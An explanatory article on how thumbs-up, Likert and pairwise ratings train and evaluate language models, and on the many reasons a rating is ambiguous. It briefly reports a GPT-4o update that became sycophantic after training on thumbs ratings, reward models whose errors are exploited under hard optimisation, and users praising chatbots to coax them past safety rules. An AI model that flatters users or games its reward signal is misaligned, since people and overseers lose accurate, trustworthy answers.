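# Ambiguity in Thumbs-Up and Likert Ratings Used to Train and Evaluate AI

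## How human ratings are used to train and evaluate AI

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, first learn to predict the next word across a very large body of text. This gives them fluent language and a good deal of factual knowledge, but no particular tendency to answer the way people would like. Developers therefore ask people to rate the model's answers with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, score them on a short scale, or choose between two answers. They use these ratings to reward the model during training and to measure its performance during evaluation.

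A rater is anyone who gives such a label, whether a paid annotator or a person using the product, and an item is what they rate, usually one answer to one prompt. Software can run tests on generated code or compare a sum with the right total, and developers now train heavily on these automatic checks. Ratings matter most where no such check exists, as when judging whether a story is engaging. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, therefore treats automatic checks as a complement to human ratings rather than a replacement.

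### The three formats

Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries gave feedback on 21 language models. Asked whether it knew who the South African president was, Flan-T5-XXL, an older model, replied with only the name Jacob Zuma. GPT-4 replied that the president was Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update, and advised checking a recent source. The rater preferred GPT-4's answer. The table below shows this real comparison with illustrative thumbs and scores.

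| Format | Question to the rater | The Zuma answer | The Ramaphosa answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary label | Is this answer good or bad? | thumbs-down | thumbs-up |
| Likert rating | How good is it, from 1 to 5? | 1 | 4 |
| Pairwise comparison | Which answer is better? | loses | wins |

A binary label takes the rater one click and records one bit of information, so a barely acceptable answer and an excellent one can both get a thumbs-up. A Likert rating allows finer distinctions. It is named after the psychologist Rensis Likert, who in 1932 introduced the survey item that runs from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", but AI researchers use the term loosely for any short ordered scale.

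Researchers also apply the term "Likert scale" to comparisons, which can confuse newcomers. *Lecture 8* of Lambert's course on these methods gives a five-point "Likert scale" on which 1 means that answer A is much better than answer B and 5 means the reverse. A 4 on that scale compares two answers, whereas a 4 in the table above rates a single answer. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a dataset of over 40,000 comparisons from the chip maker NVIDIA, raters chose from six grades between -3 (Response 1 is much better) and 3 (Response 2 is much better). The scale had no zero, so raters had to favor one response or declare that neither was valid.

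Comparisons are popular because people can usually tell which of two answers is better even when they could not write the better one themselves. But a comparison does not record how good either answer is. Lambert points out in *Preference Data* that the winning answer is often only the less bad of the two, and both may be wrong. With binary labels and Likert ratings, raters do assess each answer on its own, though what a rating means depends on where the rater draws the line between one label and the next.

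### From ratings to a reward

The usual procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The developer first chooses prompts, has the current model or closely related ones write two or more answers to each, and pays people to compare the answers. Lambert, who commissioned such data while at the AI company Hugging Face, says a small contract costs around $500,000, with weekly deliveries over about six weeks, and warns that the buyer may have to discard much of the early batches.

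Training then needs a score for every answer the model tries out, which is far more answers than people could ever rate. So the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict the ratings. In the common design this is itself a language model with its final layer swapped for one that outputs a single number. The link between that number and the raters' choices is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. For two answers A and B to the same prompt, with scores r(A) and r(B),

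P(a rater prefers A to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))).

If answers A and B have equal scores, the formula gives A a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 raises that chance to 73%, and a lead of 2 raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until the formula assigns the highest possible probability to the choices that raters made. Because the formula uses only the difference between scores, adding ten to every score would change nothing, and Liu and colleagues conclude that comparisons can determine only relative rewards. A score of 3.2 means that an answer is better than one scoring 2.5 for the same prompt, not that it is good.

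In the last step, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the score that grows as the language model drifts from its starting point. They do this because the reward model only approximates what people like, and hard optimisation tends to exploit its errors.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from Meta's social chatbots on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. On user traffic, the reward model scored the answers from the twelfth version of the chatbot model higher than the old ones in 70.7% of cases, well above the 50–65% typical of successful versions. But in a live test with users, engagement depth fell by 2.9%. The team now treats a reward-model win rate above 65% as a warning sign.

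Some methods skip the reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on the comparisons. KTO and BCO instead train it on thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels for single answers, which can come from different prompts (*Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback*, 2026).

Much of the detail that raters supply is lost before training. *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation* (2025) reviews the loss functions of several well-known RLHF projects and finds that graded comparisons are reduced to two or three values, which training then in effect averages across raters. Lambert likewise reports that almost everyone currently trains on plain wins and losses and stores the ratings without training on them. NVIDIA is a partial exception. In *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), its developers trained a generative reward model, a language model that writes an assessment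 before giving a verdict, to predict both the ranking of two answers and a helpfulness score for each.

### From ratings to an evaluation result

Each format has its own summary figure. Binary labels give an approval rate, the share of ratings that are thumbs-up, so 800 thumbs-up and 200 thumbs-down give 80%. Likert ratings give a mean score. Pairwise comparisons give a win rate, the share of comparisons in which raters prefer one model's answer to the other's.

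Developers act on these ratings. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company gives a new model to a small group of users before release and looks at their thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Meta's team had annotators chat with two models at once and pick the better reply at every turn. Their chatbot's win rate against GPT-4o rose from 37.4% for the third version to 46.2% for the seventh, where 50% would mean parity.

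Nie and colleagues also had both people and the reward model compare each early version with the one before it. People gave the newer version 50.2% to 52.5% of the wins, and the reward model gave it 53.6% to 57.6%. The reward model's higher figures are unsurprising, since the developers had optimised each new version against reward models of this kind.

Human rating is slow and expensive, so many benchmarks now use an LLM judge, a language model that rates or compares answers in place of a person. Developers still check the judge against human ratings, so any ambiguity in those ratings makes the check ambiguous too.

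### Annotators and users

Two different groups produce these labels. Annotators are paid to follow written guidelines and rate responses to prompts someone else chose. For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues recruited more than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions through the vendors Scale AI and Translated. Annotators with a relevant degree judged science questions, and those with software engineering experience judged coding questions. Three to five annotators independently judged each pair of responses and justified each choice in 10 to 50 words. They could search the web but not consult a language model.

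The team then kept the three grades closest together, dropped the pair if those grades differed by more than two points, and rounded their average to a whole number. It included pairs whose average rounded to zero in the public release but did not use them to train the reward model.

Users who click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down have no guidelines and no obligation to rate. But they usually wrote the prompt, so they know what the answer was for, while an annotator has to guess. It is unclear whether this makes them better judges. Lambert reports an open question, which he traces to the researcher John Schulman, about whether people should label answers to their own prompts at all, given the risk of rewarding flattery.

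The large developers all reserve the right to use these ratings to improve their models. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may train on the whole conversation when a user gives a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, even if that user has opted out of training. Under Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company keeps the conversation for up to five years and may train models on the feedback. Google's *Feedback* policy for AI Studio, its tool for software developers, covers thumbs, written comments and votes between answers, and lists improving the company's machine learning as one purpose.

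A company's permission to train on thumbs ratings does not show how much they count in training, and only a few disclosures help show this. In April 2025, OpenAI added a reward signal from ChatGPT thumbs ratings to an update of its GPT-4o model. It began withdrawing the update within days because the model had become sycophantic, or too eager to please. The company's early assessment was that this signal and other changes had together weakened its primary reward signal. Meta used its annotators' comparisons as the main reward from the start because the team could control their quality, while users' clicks remained noisy even after heavy filtering. The team ultimately used predicted thumbs-up ratings, along with predictions of whether the user would keep chatting, only to help select examples for fine-tuning.

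### What developers use in 2025 and 2026

Graded comparisons are the most common format in published datasets. In 2022, Anthropic's annotators compared answers on an eight-point scale that did not allow ties. A year later, UltraFeedback used ratings from GPT-4 instead of people, a practice called AI feedback. It is much cheaper than human feedback, and Liu and colleagues cite results in which it performs as well on summarisation and dialogue. Wang and colleagues object that such a dataset can be no better than its judge, that GPT-4 agreed with the reference labels of one standard test only 86.0% of the time, and that it favours answers in its own style. They also observe that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists in 2025 despite owning the strongest models, which shows that these companies find some human labels worth paying for, though not how many they use.

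Developers who publish their methods have since differed in how much they rely on human annotation. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese developer DeepSeek dropped the conventional reward model, which requires extensive human annotation. For tasks without an automatic check, the language model itself grades answers against rubrics (written lists of criteria), and DeepSeek reports good results with "only a minimal set of diverse human annotations". NVIDIA relied more on human feedback for *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026). It trained a generative reward model on HelpSteer3, votes from the public comparison site Arena and newly collected human preferences, and it ended Nemotron's training with a separate RLHF stage.

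*JudgmentBench* (2026) describes rubrics and human preferences as the two dominant kinds of supervision for tasks whose answers are hard to check automatically. The two can overlap, because a rubric may itself depend on human comparisons. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), for instance, a model that writes rubrics receives its main reward when its rubric ranks the report people preferred above the one they rejected.

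The mix of human and AI preference data used to train the leading closed models is not publicly known, according to Lambert. But demand for human comparisons in evaluation is growing. Lambert reports that Arena reached about $100 million in annualised revenue in 2026, roughly eight months after it began selling such tests to companies.

### One label, one meaning

None of the calculations above accounts for who gave the label. In the Bradley–Terry formula, the score r(A) depends only on the prompt and the answer. If one rater always prefers A and another always prefers B, the fitted scores are equal, as they would be for a single rater who could not decide. An approval rate gives a thumbs-up from someone who gives them often the same weight as one from someone who almost never does. A mean score adds one person's 4 to another's as if both used the scale in the same way. Treating ratings from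 different people as if one person had given them all is called pooling, and it assumes that a label has the same meaning whoever gives it.

In the three subsets of Wang and colleagues' data that Scale AI's annotators labelled, the grades cluster around -2 and 2, meaning that one answer is "better" than the other. In the multilingual subset, labelled by Translated's annotators, the grades cluster around zero. The researchers suggest two possible explanations. The multilingual prompts may have been easier, so the answers differed less in quality. Or Scale AI may have taught its annotators, openly or tacitly, to give stronger judgements, in which case one workforce's "better" and the other's "slightly better" could stand for the same opinion.

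## How the same rating can mean different things

Scale AI's and Translated's annotators may have drawn the line between "slightly better" and "better" in different places. Raters can also judge by different criteria, compare an answer with different things, face a borderline case, or give a rating without a settled view. These five problems need different remedies. For example, clearer guidelines can specify which criteria to use, but they don't help a rater who has no settled view.

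### The threshold model

Suppose that a rater forms a view of an answer's merit, m, on a scale from 0 to 1. On any given occasion, mood or hasty reading adds some noise, e, which can be positive or negative. The rater's thresholds t(1), t(2) and so on divide the scale into labels, and the rater gives label k when

t(k−1) ≤ m + e < t(k).

A five-point Likert scale has four thresholds between its labels, while a binary scale has one. In the table below, two raters agree on the quality of three answers, and their ratings contain no noise. The strict rater approves answers with a quality of 0.7 or higher, and the lenient rater approves those at 0.4 or higher.

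| Answer | Merit in both raters' view | Strict rater | Lenient rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.45 | thumbs-down | thumbs-up |
| B | 0.60 | thumbs-down | thumbs-up |
| C | 0.80 | thumbs-up | thumbs-up |

The raters agree completely about merit but give different labels to two of the three answers. The strict rater's approval rate is 33% and the lenient rater's is 100%. Pooling their labels gives 67%, which matches neither rater's rate. Identical labels can also hide sharp disagreement. If the strict rater judged the merit of a fourth answer to be 0.75 and the lenient rater judged it to be 0.45, both would click thumbs-up.

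Noise makes single labels even less reliable. If the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1, the strict rater approves answer B about 16% of the time and the lenient rater rejects answer A about 31% of the time, even though neither rater's opinion has changed.

In *The wisdom of collective grading*, Lyon and Morreau (2017) simulate panels of experts who grade how probable various events are. Each simulated expert has a private estimate, which contains some error, and personal thresholds that turn the estimate into a grade. They treat the exact estimate as a convenient fiction, like a centre of mass in physics, which marks where a spread-out thing is located, and do not claim that real people have exact numbers in their heads.

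A rater who approves nearly everything is a hard case for this model. The rater may have a low threshold or may think highly of all the answers, and the labels would be identical either way. Asking two such raters to rank the answers helps only partly. If their rankings match, they agree about which answers are better, but one could still have a higher opinion of the whole set.

### Evidence from probability words

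Merit has no unit, so researchers can't directly measure where a rater's threshold lies. They can test words such as "likely" more directly by asking people which probabilities they have in mind.

*Vague verbiage in forecasting* describes an informal test by the forecasting company Good Judgment at a workshop. The trainer told participants that in 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff had given a CIA plan to topple Fidel Castro a "fair chance" of success. When asked what probability that phrase meant, participants gave answers from 15% to 75%, with a median of 60%.

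*Measuring the vague meanings of probability terms* (Wallsten, Budescu and colleagues, 1986) reports two experiments that used comparisons to measure how well words such as "doubtful" and "probable" fitted each probability, on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 1 (definitely). Lyon and Morreau reprint the results, as redrawn by Morgan in 2014, and conclude that people can mean very different things by "probable", "possible" and "doubtful". They base two fictional experts on these results. One starts saying "good chance" at a probability of 0.35, the other at 0.6. According to Lyon and Morreau, researchers have found gaps this wide even in culturally similar groups.

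A word for probability can have a stable typical meaning in a group even when members draw its boundaries in different places. *Quantitative Meanings of Verbal Probability Expressions* (1989) measured 18 expressions in three ways and found very similar results each time. Phrases built on "probable" meant the same as phrases built on "likely". These studies give good reason to expect that people who rate AI answers have different thresholds, but they cannot show how large the differences are.

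### Ambiguity, vagueness and underspecification

In everyday English, "ambiguous" describes any unclear rating. Grinsell explains in *An argument for vagueness with holes* that linguists and philosophers of language use the word more narrowly. An ambiguous word has two or more separate meanings. "Bank," for example, can mean a financial institution or the side of a river. A vague word, such as "tall," has a meaning without a clear boundary. We may know that Clarence is exactly 5 feet 11 inches and still be unsure whether he is tall. An underspecified statement leaves something out. For example, "a woman wrote *Middlemarch*" doesn't identify the woman.

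The table below matches these terms to the five problems and gives an observation that would help reveal each.

| Problem | Closest term | Revealing observation |
|---|---|---|
| Different thresholds | vagueness, which each rater resolves differently | raters put the answers in the same order, but one approves more of them |
| Different criteria | ambiguity | raters give different reasons when asked |
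| Different comparison classes | underspecification | a rater's label changes when the comparison set changes |
| Borderline case | vagueness | when asked again, a rater changes labels only near the threshold |
| No settled view | none of the three | when asked again, a rater changes labels even on plain cases |

The match is loosest for criteria, because the senses of "good" overlap, unlike the two senses of "bank". If a rater has no settled view, clarifying the question would not recover a meaning from the label. All five can lower an agreement coefficient, the usual measure of how often raters give the same label, so a low value does not show which one is responsible.

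### Different criteria

Suppose a user who has just lost her job asks whether her severance offer is fair, and the model replies accurately but curtly. A rater who cares most about accuracy clicks thumbs-up, and one who cares most about tone clicks thumbs-down. If the answer had been accurate and kind, both would have clicked thumbs-up, and nobody would have noticed from the ratings that they were judging different things.

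If two raters agree on what makes an answer good and differ only in their threshold for approval, the lenient rater will approve everything the strict one approves, apart from noise. But if one rater approves a curt, accurate answer and rejects a kind, inaccurate one, while the other does the reverse, different thresholds can't explain their ratings. A single case could be noise. Repeated ratings would help rule that out, as would written reasons like those NVIDIA collected for HelpSteer3-Preference.

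*Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) points out that one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. Interviews would expose the difference, as would statistical tests of whether particular items work differently for different groups of raters. Asking the same annotators again would not, because someone who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will answer consistently.

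In *The Empty Signifier Problem*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) compare the word "alignment" to what the political theorist Ernesto Laclau called an empty signifier, a term without a fixed meaning that people can rally around because each group fills it in differently. They ask dataset designers to decide whether to impose one definition or record many. Designers who impose one take a prescriptive approach, writing detailed guidelines and treating disagreement as error, while those who record many take a descriptive approach, leaving terms open and treating disagreement as information.

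For WebGPT, a model that answered questions using web searches, OpenAI gave its contractors a video and detailed instructions to make comparisons as unambiguous as possible. Anthropic mostly let its crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. Guidelines do not entirely remove ambiguity. Kirk and colleagues cite a project at the Chinese company Baidu in which annotators received precise definitions of terms such as "coherence" and still often disagreed.

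"Empty" is too strong for many ordinary cases. For example, a chatbot that only repeats the user's question is unhelpful on any of these readings. The choice of reading matters most when an answer does well on one criterion and badly on another.

### Different comparison classes

"Ruth is tall" can mean different things depending on whether we are comparing her with other six-year-olds or with basketball players. Linguists call the group used for comparison the comparison class. Likewise, a thumbs-up for a sonnet could mean that it is good for one written by a chatbot, or that it is a good sonnet.

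A rater who thinks "good, for a chatbot" is hard to tell apart from one with a low threshold for any sonnet, because both will approve many mediocre ones. A researcher could distinguish them by showing both raters one of these sonnets again and saying that a published poet wrote it. Only the rater who was making allowances for chatbots should lower the rating.

Raters can also judge an answer against the others on screen. Lyon and Morreau assume that their simulated experts use absolute grades, so the right grade for an item does not depend on the other items being considered. With such grades, people can divide the items among themselves and merge the results. But if a rater gives a 4 to the best answer in each batch, a 4 means something different in a weak batch than in a strong one.

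A rating may depend on the other answers the rater sees, and common ways of collecting ratings make this hard to rule out. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) asked people to write a prompt and then rate answers from up to four models, using sliders that ran from "Terrible" to "Perfect" and recorded scores from 1 to 100 without displaying them. The highest-rated model then continued the conversation, and at each later turn people rated two of its answers. These scores were closer together than those in the first round. This could be because answers from one model tend to resemble each other, but raters may also have been adjusting their scores to the choices in front of them. Showing the same answer alone, beside better answers, and beside worse ones would help separate these explanations.

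PRISM gave raters no guidelines on what makes a good response, because its designers wanted to capture differences of opinion. They acknowledge that sliders add some noise to each person's scores, and that these scores are harder to compare between people than rankings are.

### Borderline cases

Suppose 100 words is an acceptable length for an answer, and adding one word never makes an acceptable answer too long. If we keep adding words one at a time, it follows that 10,000 words is acceptable too. This is a version of the sorites paradox, which the ancient Greeks told about heaps of sand. Many raters would accept both assumptions and still reject the conclusion, because they have no exact length at which their view changes.

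Wallsten and colleagues' measurements allow for a zone in which a word fits to some degree, instead of a sharp threshold. In the threshold model, noise creates a similar zone. The label depends only on the gap between the rater's view of merit and the rater's threshold, so small day-to-day shifts in either one produce the same mixture of labels if the shifts are the same size. Asking a rater again can therefore show how wide the uncertain zone is, but not whether the rater's view or threshold is moving.

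Grinsell suggests a deeper cause: applying a vague word means combining several standards into one. He illustrates this with two campers, Nino and Elena, who must agree on a spot on the shore of a circular lake. They want a rule that respects their choice when they agree, gives them an equal say, and never turns a small change of preference into a large change of spot. Camping halfway along the shorter stretch of shore between their choices meets the first two conditions but fails the third, because the halfway spot jumps across the lake when Nino's choice moves past the point directly opposite Elena's. The economist Graciela Chichilnisky proved that no rule can meet all three conditions.

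Grinsell argues that the same conflict arises when we weigh the different standards behind a word such as "tall". If he is right, a rater who balances accuracy against tone might have no stable cutoff, however carefully they think. But his argument works only if we ignore how strongly each standard counts, because ignoring this places the standards on a circle. If we keep their strengths, a plain average meets all three conditions.

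Two different labels for the same answer could mean that the rater was careless or that the answer was borderline. The rater's other labels are a better clue, because a careful rater should still be consistent about answers that are clearly good or clearly bad. For a borderline answer, a careful rater may also consider both labels reasonable, and a form that accepts only one hides part of their view.

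### Ratings without a settled view

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people asked the same political questions at different times gave only weakly related answers to several of them. Many apparently had no opinion but answered anyway. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes. People may give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Answers change markedly when a survey adds a "don't know" option.

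A constructed preference is one that someone forms while answering, from whatever considerations come to mind, and it can depend on the rating format. In experiments by Lichtenstein and Slovic in 1971, people chose one option over another and then gave the rejected option a higher number. A pairwise comparison and a Likert rating could therefore favour different answers even when the same person gives both.

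Ghafouri and colleagues looked for both in AI data. In PRISM, they found 44 cases in which the same person gave ratings at least 15 points apart to identical answers from the same model to the same prompt. They sorted the cases by what they considered the most likely cause.

| Researchers' classification | Cases | Example | Scores from one rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | a polite reply to "Hello" | 10, 50 and 100 |
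| Constructed preference | 14 | a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact | 4 | a reply that only repeated the prompt | 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled view | 1 | agreement with a political claim about insurrection | 63 and 85 |

The "Hello" scores cover almost the whole scale, so they are hard to explain as a borderline case. The rater may still have had a view, because the researchers matched the prompt, the answer and the model, but not the other answers on the screen. A plain greeting may deserve a higher score when the three answers beside it are poor.

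Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that their classification is interpretive and that they could not observe what raters were thinking. They report that all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings, were non-attitudes, but this follows partly from their method, which treated generic content as a sign of a non-attitude. The 25 non-attitudes they identified make up 57% of the contradictions they selected, but do not show how common non-attitudes are overall because they examined only contradictory ratings.

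The paper's estimates of how common contradictions are vary widely. In its main results for PRISM, the same person's ratings differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 pairs of similar items (20%). In a check using the same similarity cutoff, they differed by that much in 55% of 43,933 pairs. The larger set may include different answers to the same prompt, which a careful rater could well score differently.

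The researchers also used PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people scored the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. They found three pairs of prompts that they judged to make the same request in different words. In 16.7% of 281 cases, a rater's two scores were more than 30 points apart. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request to increase its power by adjusting boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

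The researchers interpreted this as a constructed preference that depends on surface wording. But a single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and raters on average scored the first reactor prompt 15 points higher than the second, so some may have seen a real difference between the two. For a pair of harmless questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives, only 5% of raters gave the two questions scores more than 30 points apart.

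Ghafouri and colleagues partly accept the objection that developers don't need to sort these cases because a good statistical model can treat them all as noise. Someone who prefers answer A to answer B in 75% of situations has a weak preference, and training on it can be reasonable. But if someone has no preference, collecting more ratings cannot uncover one. The distinction matters for projects such as *PRISM-X* (2026), which uses PRISM ratings to adapt models to individual people and so relies on those ratings reflecting something stable about each person.

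As a basic check, the researchers recommend showing annotators 5–8% of their items again, with at least 20 other items in between. They estimate that repeating 5% would add $250 to the cost of a $5,000 project.

### Where the 18.6% figure comes from

In the same 2026 paper, Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing inconsistent raters from the PluriHarms data changed the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts, which suggests that unreliable raters have large effects.

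In this analysis, the researchers grouped prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and measured how much each rater's scores varied within a theme. They then divided this by the variation expected from a random selection of that rater's scores. A rater can therefore be called "inconsistent" without having contradicted themselves about the same prompt. For example, a rater who carefully separates mild from severe prompts about self-harm can look less consistent than one who gives every such prompt a 90.

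The more consistent half of raters gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average than the less consistent half. Removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about half that much, although the paper's abstract presents the full gap as the effect of filtering out inconsistent raters.

To see how majority labels would change, the researchers simulated panels of five raters and used a score of 50 as the threshold for harm. Panels of more consistent raters reached a different majority from panels drawn from all raters on 17 prompts, and panels of less consistent raters did so on 11. The researchers do not give the total number of prompts in this simulation, so it is unclear how they got 18.6% from these counts.

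Different thresholds could explain much of this result. The more consistent raters also gave higher scores, so selecting them would push some prompts above 50 even if both groups were equally reliable. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or weighting raters this way would produce a better reward model.

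## What a user's thumbs-up, thumbs-down or silence tells a developer

Unlike a paid annotator, a user who clicks thumbs-up may be thanking the chatbot or encouraging it to continue. Most users don't click at all, so a developer who wants to learn from users has to interpret silence as well as clicks.

### Five readings of one click

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how long to boil an egg for a soft yolk. It replies with four paragraphs on the chemistry of eggs, and she asks for a shorter answer. It then writes, "Six minutes in boiling water, then straight into cold water. Enjoy your breakfast!" She clicks thumbs-up.

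| What she may mean | What training should reinforce | Mistake to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| The answer is correct | the six-minute figure | rewarding the cheerful ending |
| I like it | the brevity and friendly tone | taking the click as evidence that six minutes is right |
| Thank you | nothing in particular | rewarding farewells because people click as they leave |
| Do more of this | short answers for this user | short answers for everyone |
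| This is better than last time | the second answer over the first | treating the second answer as good in itself |

A thumbs-down would be just as ambiguous. She might give it because the yolk set hard, or because she is still cross about the four paragraphs. It can also be unclear what the user is rating. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed thumbs ratings from users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude and caution that the feedback applies to whole conversations rather than single answers.

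User reactions have several meanings in real data. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied the Love Reaction, a heart that users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach to an answer. They found that people often used it to end a conversation warmly, which expresses thanks more than a judgment that the answer was correct.

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied the comments people type rather than the buttons they click. In conversations from Chatbot Arena, a comparison site now called Arena, the prompts that led to praise were of lower quality than randomly chosen ones. Many came from users who praised the model to encourage it to break its safety rules. In WildChat, a collection of more everyday conversations, the prompts that led to praise had the highest average quality. So depending on the setting, praise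 could follow either a good answer to a demanding question or a successful attempt to get the model to break its rules.

### People teaching simple agents

Researchers who build robots and game-playing agents encountered this problem long before chatbots. In the simplest method, the agent tries to maximise a trainer's rewards, like points in a game. But Thomaz and Breazeal reported in 2006 that people teaching an agent used rewards to guide what it did next, as well as to judge what it had just done. An algorithm that credits every reward to the last action can therefore reinforce the wrong action.

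Ho and colleagues asked in 2015 whether people who teach with rewards and punishments are reinforcing behaviour or communicating. If a trainer praises a virtual dog each time it steps back onto a path, a dog that maximises praise will step off and on again forever, although the trainer only meant that stepping back was right. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) cites the 2015 study among the evidence that agents which treat feedback as points often fall into such loops.

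MacGlashan and colleagues tested whether trainers judge an action in itself or against the learner's usual behaviour. They asked people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for paid online tasks, to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. A "bad" dog walked straight through the green, an "alright" dog took a detour around it, and a "good" dog took the shortest permitted route. After each step, participants moved a slider between punishment and reward, which the researchers coded from -50 to 50.

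The researchers had scripted the dog's behaviour. Each participant watched two bad, two alright or two good runs, and then everyone watched the same alright run. The table shows how they rated that run's first step.

| First two runs | Mean rating | Median rating |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | -18.3 | -23.5 |
| Good | -10.8 | -18 |

People who had seen a bad dog tended to reward the step, and the others tended to punish it. To model this, MacGlashan and colleagues use a quantity called the advantage:

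A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

Here Q(s, a) is the total future reward the learner can expect if it takes action a in situation s and then behaves as usual, and V(s) is the total if it behaves as usual from the start. Suppose walking through the green is worth 2, the detour 6 and the shortest route 9. The detour then has an advantage of +4 for a dog that usually walks through the green and -3 for one that usually takes the shortest route. The formula may also explain why trainers give less feedback as training goes on, since doing the right thing is no improvement once the dog does it reliably. The researchers acknowledge that tired trainers would also give less feedback over time.

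The formula does not fit the experiment exactly. For a dog that was already alright, another alright run has an advantage of zero, yet the participants who saw this dog gave the lowest ratings on average. They may have lost patience with a dog that never found the shortest route, although their ratings did not differ significantly from those of people who had seen a good dog.

The researchers then built COACH, an algorithm that treats feedback as an estimate of the advantage, and used it to teach a small wheeled robot five behaviours in under two minutes each. An older algorithm called TAMER, which treats feedback as a score for the action itself, learned only three and tended to forget. In one demonstration with TAMER, the trainer taught the robot to stay still by giving many rewards in quick succession. When the trainer then gave a single reward, the robot drove off, because TAMER treated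 the smaller total as a lower score. The trainer was one of the researchers, so the robot tests show what a skilled teacher can do rather than how ordinary users behave. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extends COACH to deep neural networks and still treats feedback as a relative judgement.

All these agents were simple, choosing among a handful of movements, and their trainers had set out to teach them, whereas a chatbot user usually just wants an answer. Still, the dog experiment gives some reason to expect that some clicks will mean "better than last time". A user who has watched a chatbot fail three times may approve a fourth answer she would have rejected as a first.

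### What silence means

Trainers also differ in when they give no feedback. Some mostly reward right actions and stay silent after mistakes, while others mostly punish mistakes and stay silent after right actions. Loftin and colleagues designed an algorithm called SABL to infer which kind of trainer it has. MacGlashan and colleagues write that SABL can learn the parameters in its model for how often a trainer gives explicit reward or punishment.

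The meaning of a user's silence depends on how often they reward right actions and punish wrong ones. Suppose an agent's actions are right half the time. Ann rewards 80% of right actions and punishes 10% of wrong ones, while Ben rewards 10% of right actions and punishes 80% of wrong ones. When Ann gives no feedback, the chance that the action was right is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.9), or 18%. When Ben gives none, it is 82%.

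SABL assumes that these habits do not depend on how the agent is currently behaving, but MacGlashan and colleagues found in an experiment that they do. If Ann stops rewarding the dog for something it has mastered, the algorithm could misclassify her silence as disapproval.

Most chatbot users click too rarely for a developer to learn their individual habits. Han and colleagues applied one rule to all users, counting an answer as 1 if it received a Love Reaction and 0 if it did not. About 0.1% of answers received one, so the rest would count as 0 whether the user was delighted, indifferent or furious. For training, the researchers raised the share of positive examples to 10% in a dataset of one million.

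This rule can work because the reward model estimates the probability of a heart. The model can rank answers well even if most good answers receive no heart, as long as better answers receive hearts more often. The ranking goes wrong when users give hearts for something other than quality, such as a goodbye. A user who gives no heart does not necessarily disapprove of the answer, just as a voter who leaves a candidate unmarked on an approval ballot does not necessarily oppose that candidate.

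### Who clicks

Professional users rarely click thumbs-up or thumbs-down. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) followed 372 developers at Google as they used an internal coding assistant for nine weeks. The developers rated about 200 of roughly 36,000 turns (0.6%), in 2% of conversations.

People choose whether to rate a response, and that choice can depend on how satisfied they are. Statisticians call such data "missing not at random." A small number of ratings would not be a serious problem if they were randomly chosen, because 200 would be enough to estimate an approval rate to within about seven percentage points.

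Suppose a chatbot satisfies the user in 9,000 of 10,000 conversations. If 1% of satisfied users click thumbs-up and 10% of dissatisfied users click thumbs-down, the developer receives 90 thumbs-up and 100 thumbs-down. The approval rate is 47%, although 90% of users were satisfied. Collecting ten times as many conversations would not change that rate. Silence adds little information, because a user who doesn't click has a 91% chance of being satisfied, barely above the 90% for all users.

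A developer cannot detect the error from the counts, because the same 90 thumbs-up and 100 thumbs-down would result if only 4,500 users were satisfied and 2% of them clicked, while about 1.8% of the 5,500 dissatisfied users did. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) examine this problem and test corrections in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*. They treated GPT-4's scores in the UltraFeedback dataset as the truth and simulated users whose chance of clicking depended on their satisfaction and the topic.

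| Method | Error in estimated quality, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Plain approval rate | 25 to 43 |
| Statistical models with vague assumptions about click rates | 22 to 33 |
| Statistical model with rough prior information about click rates | 4 to 13 |

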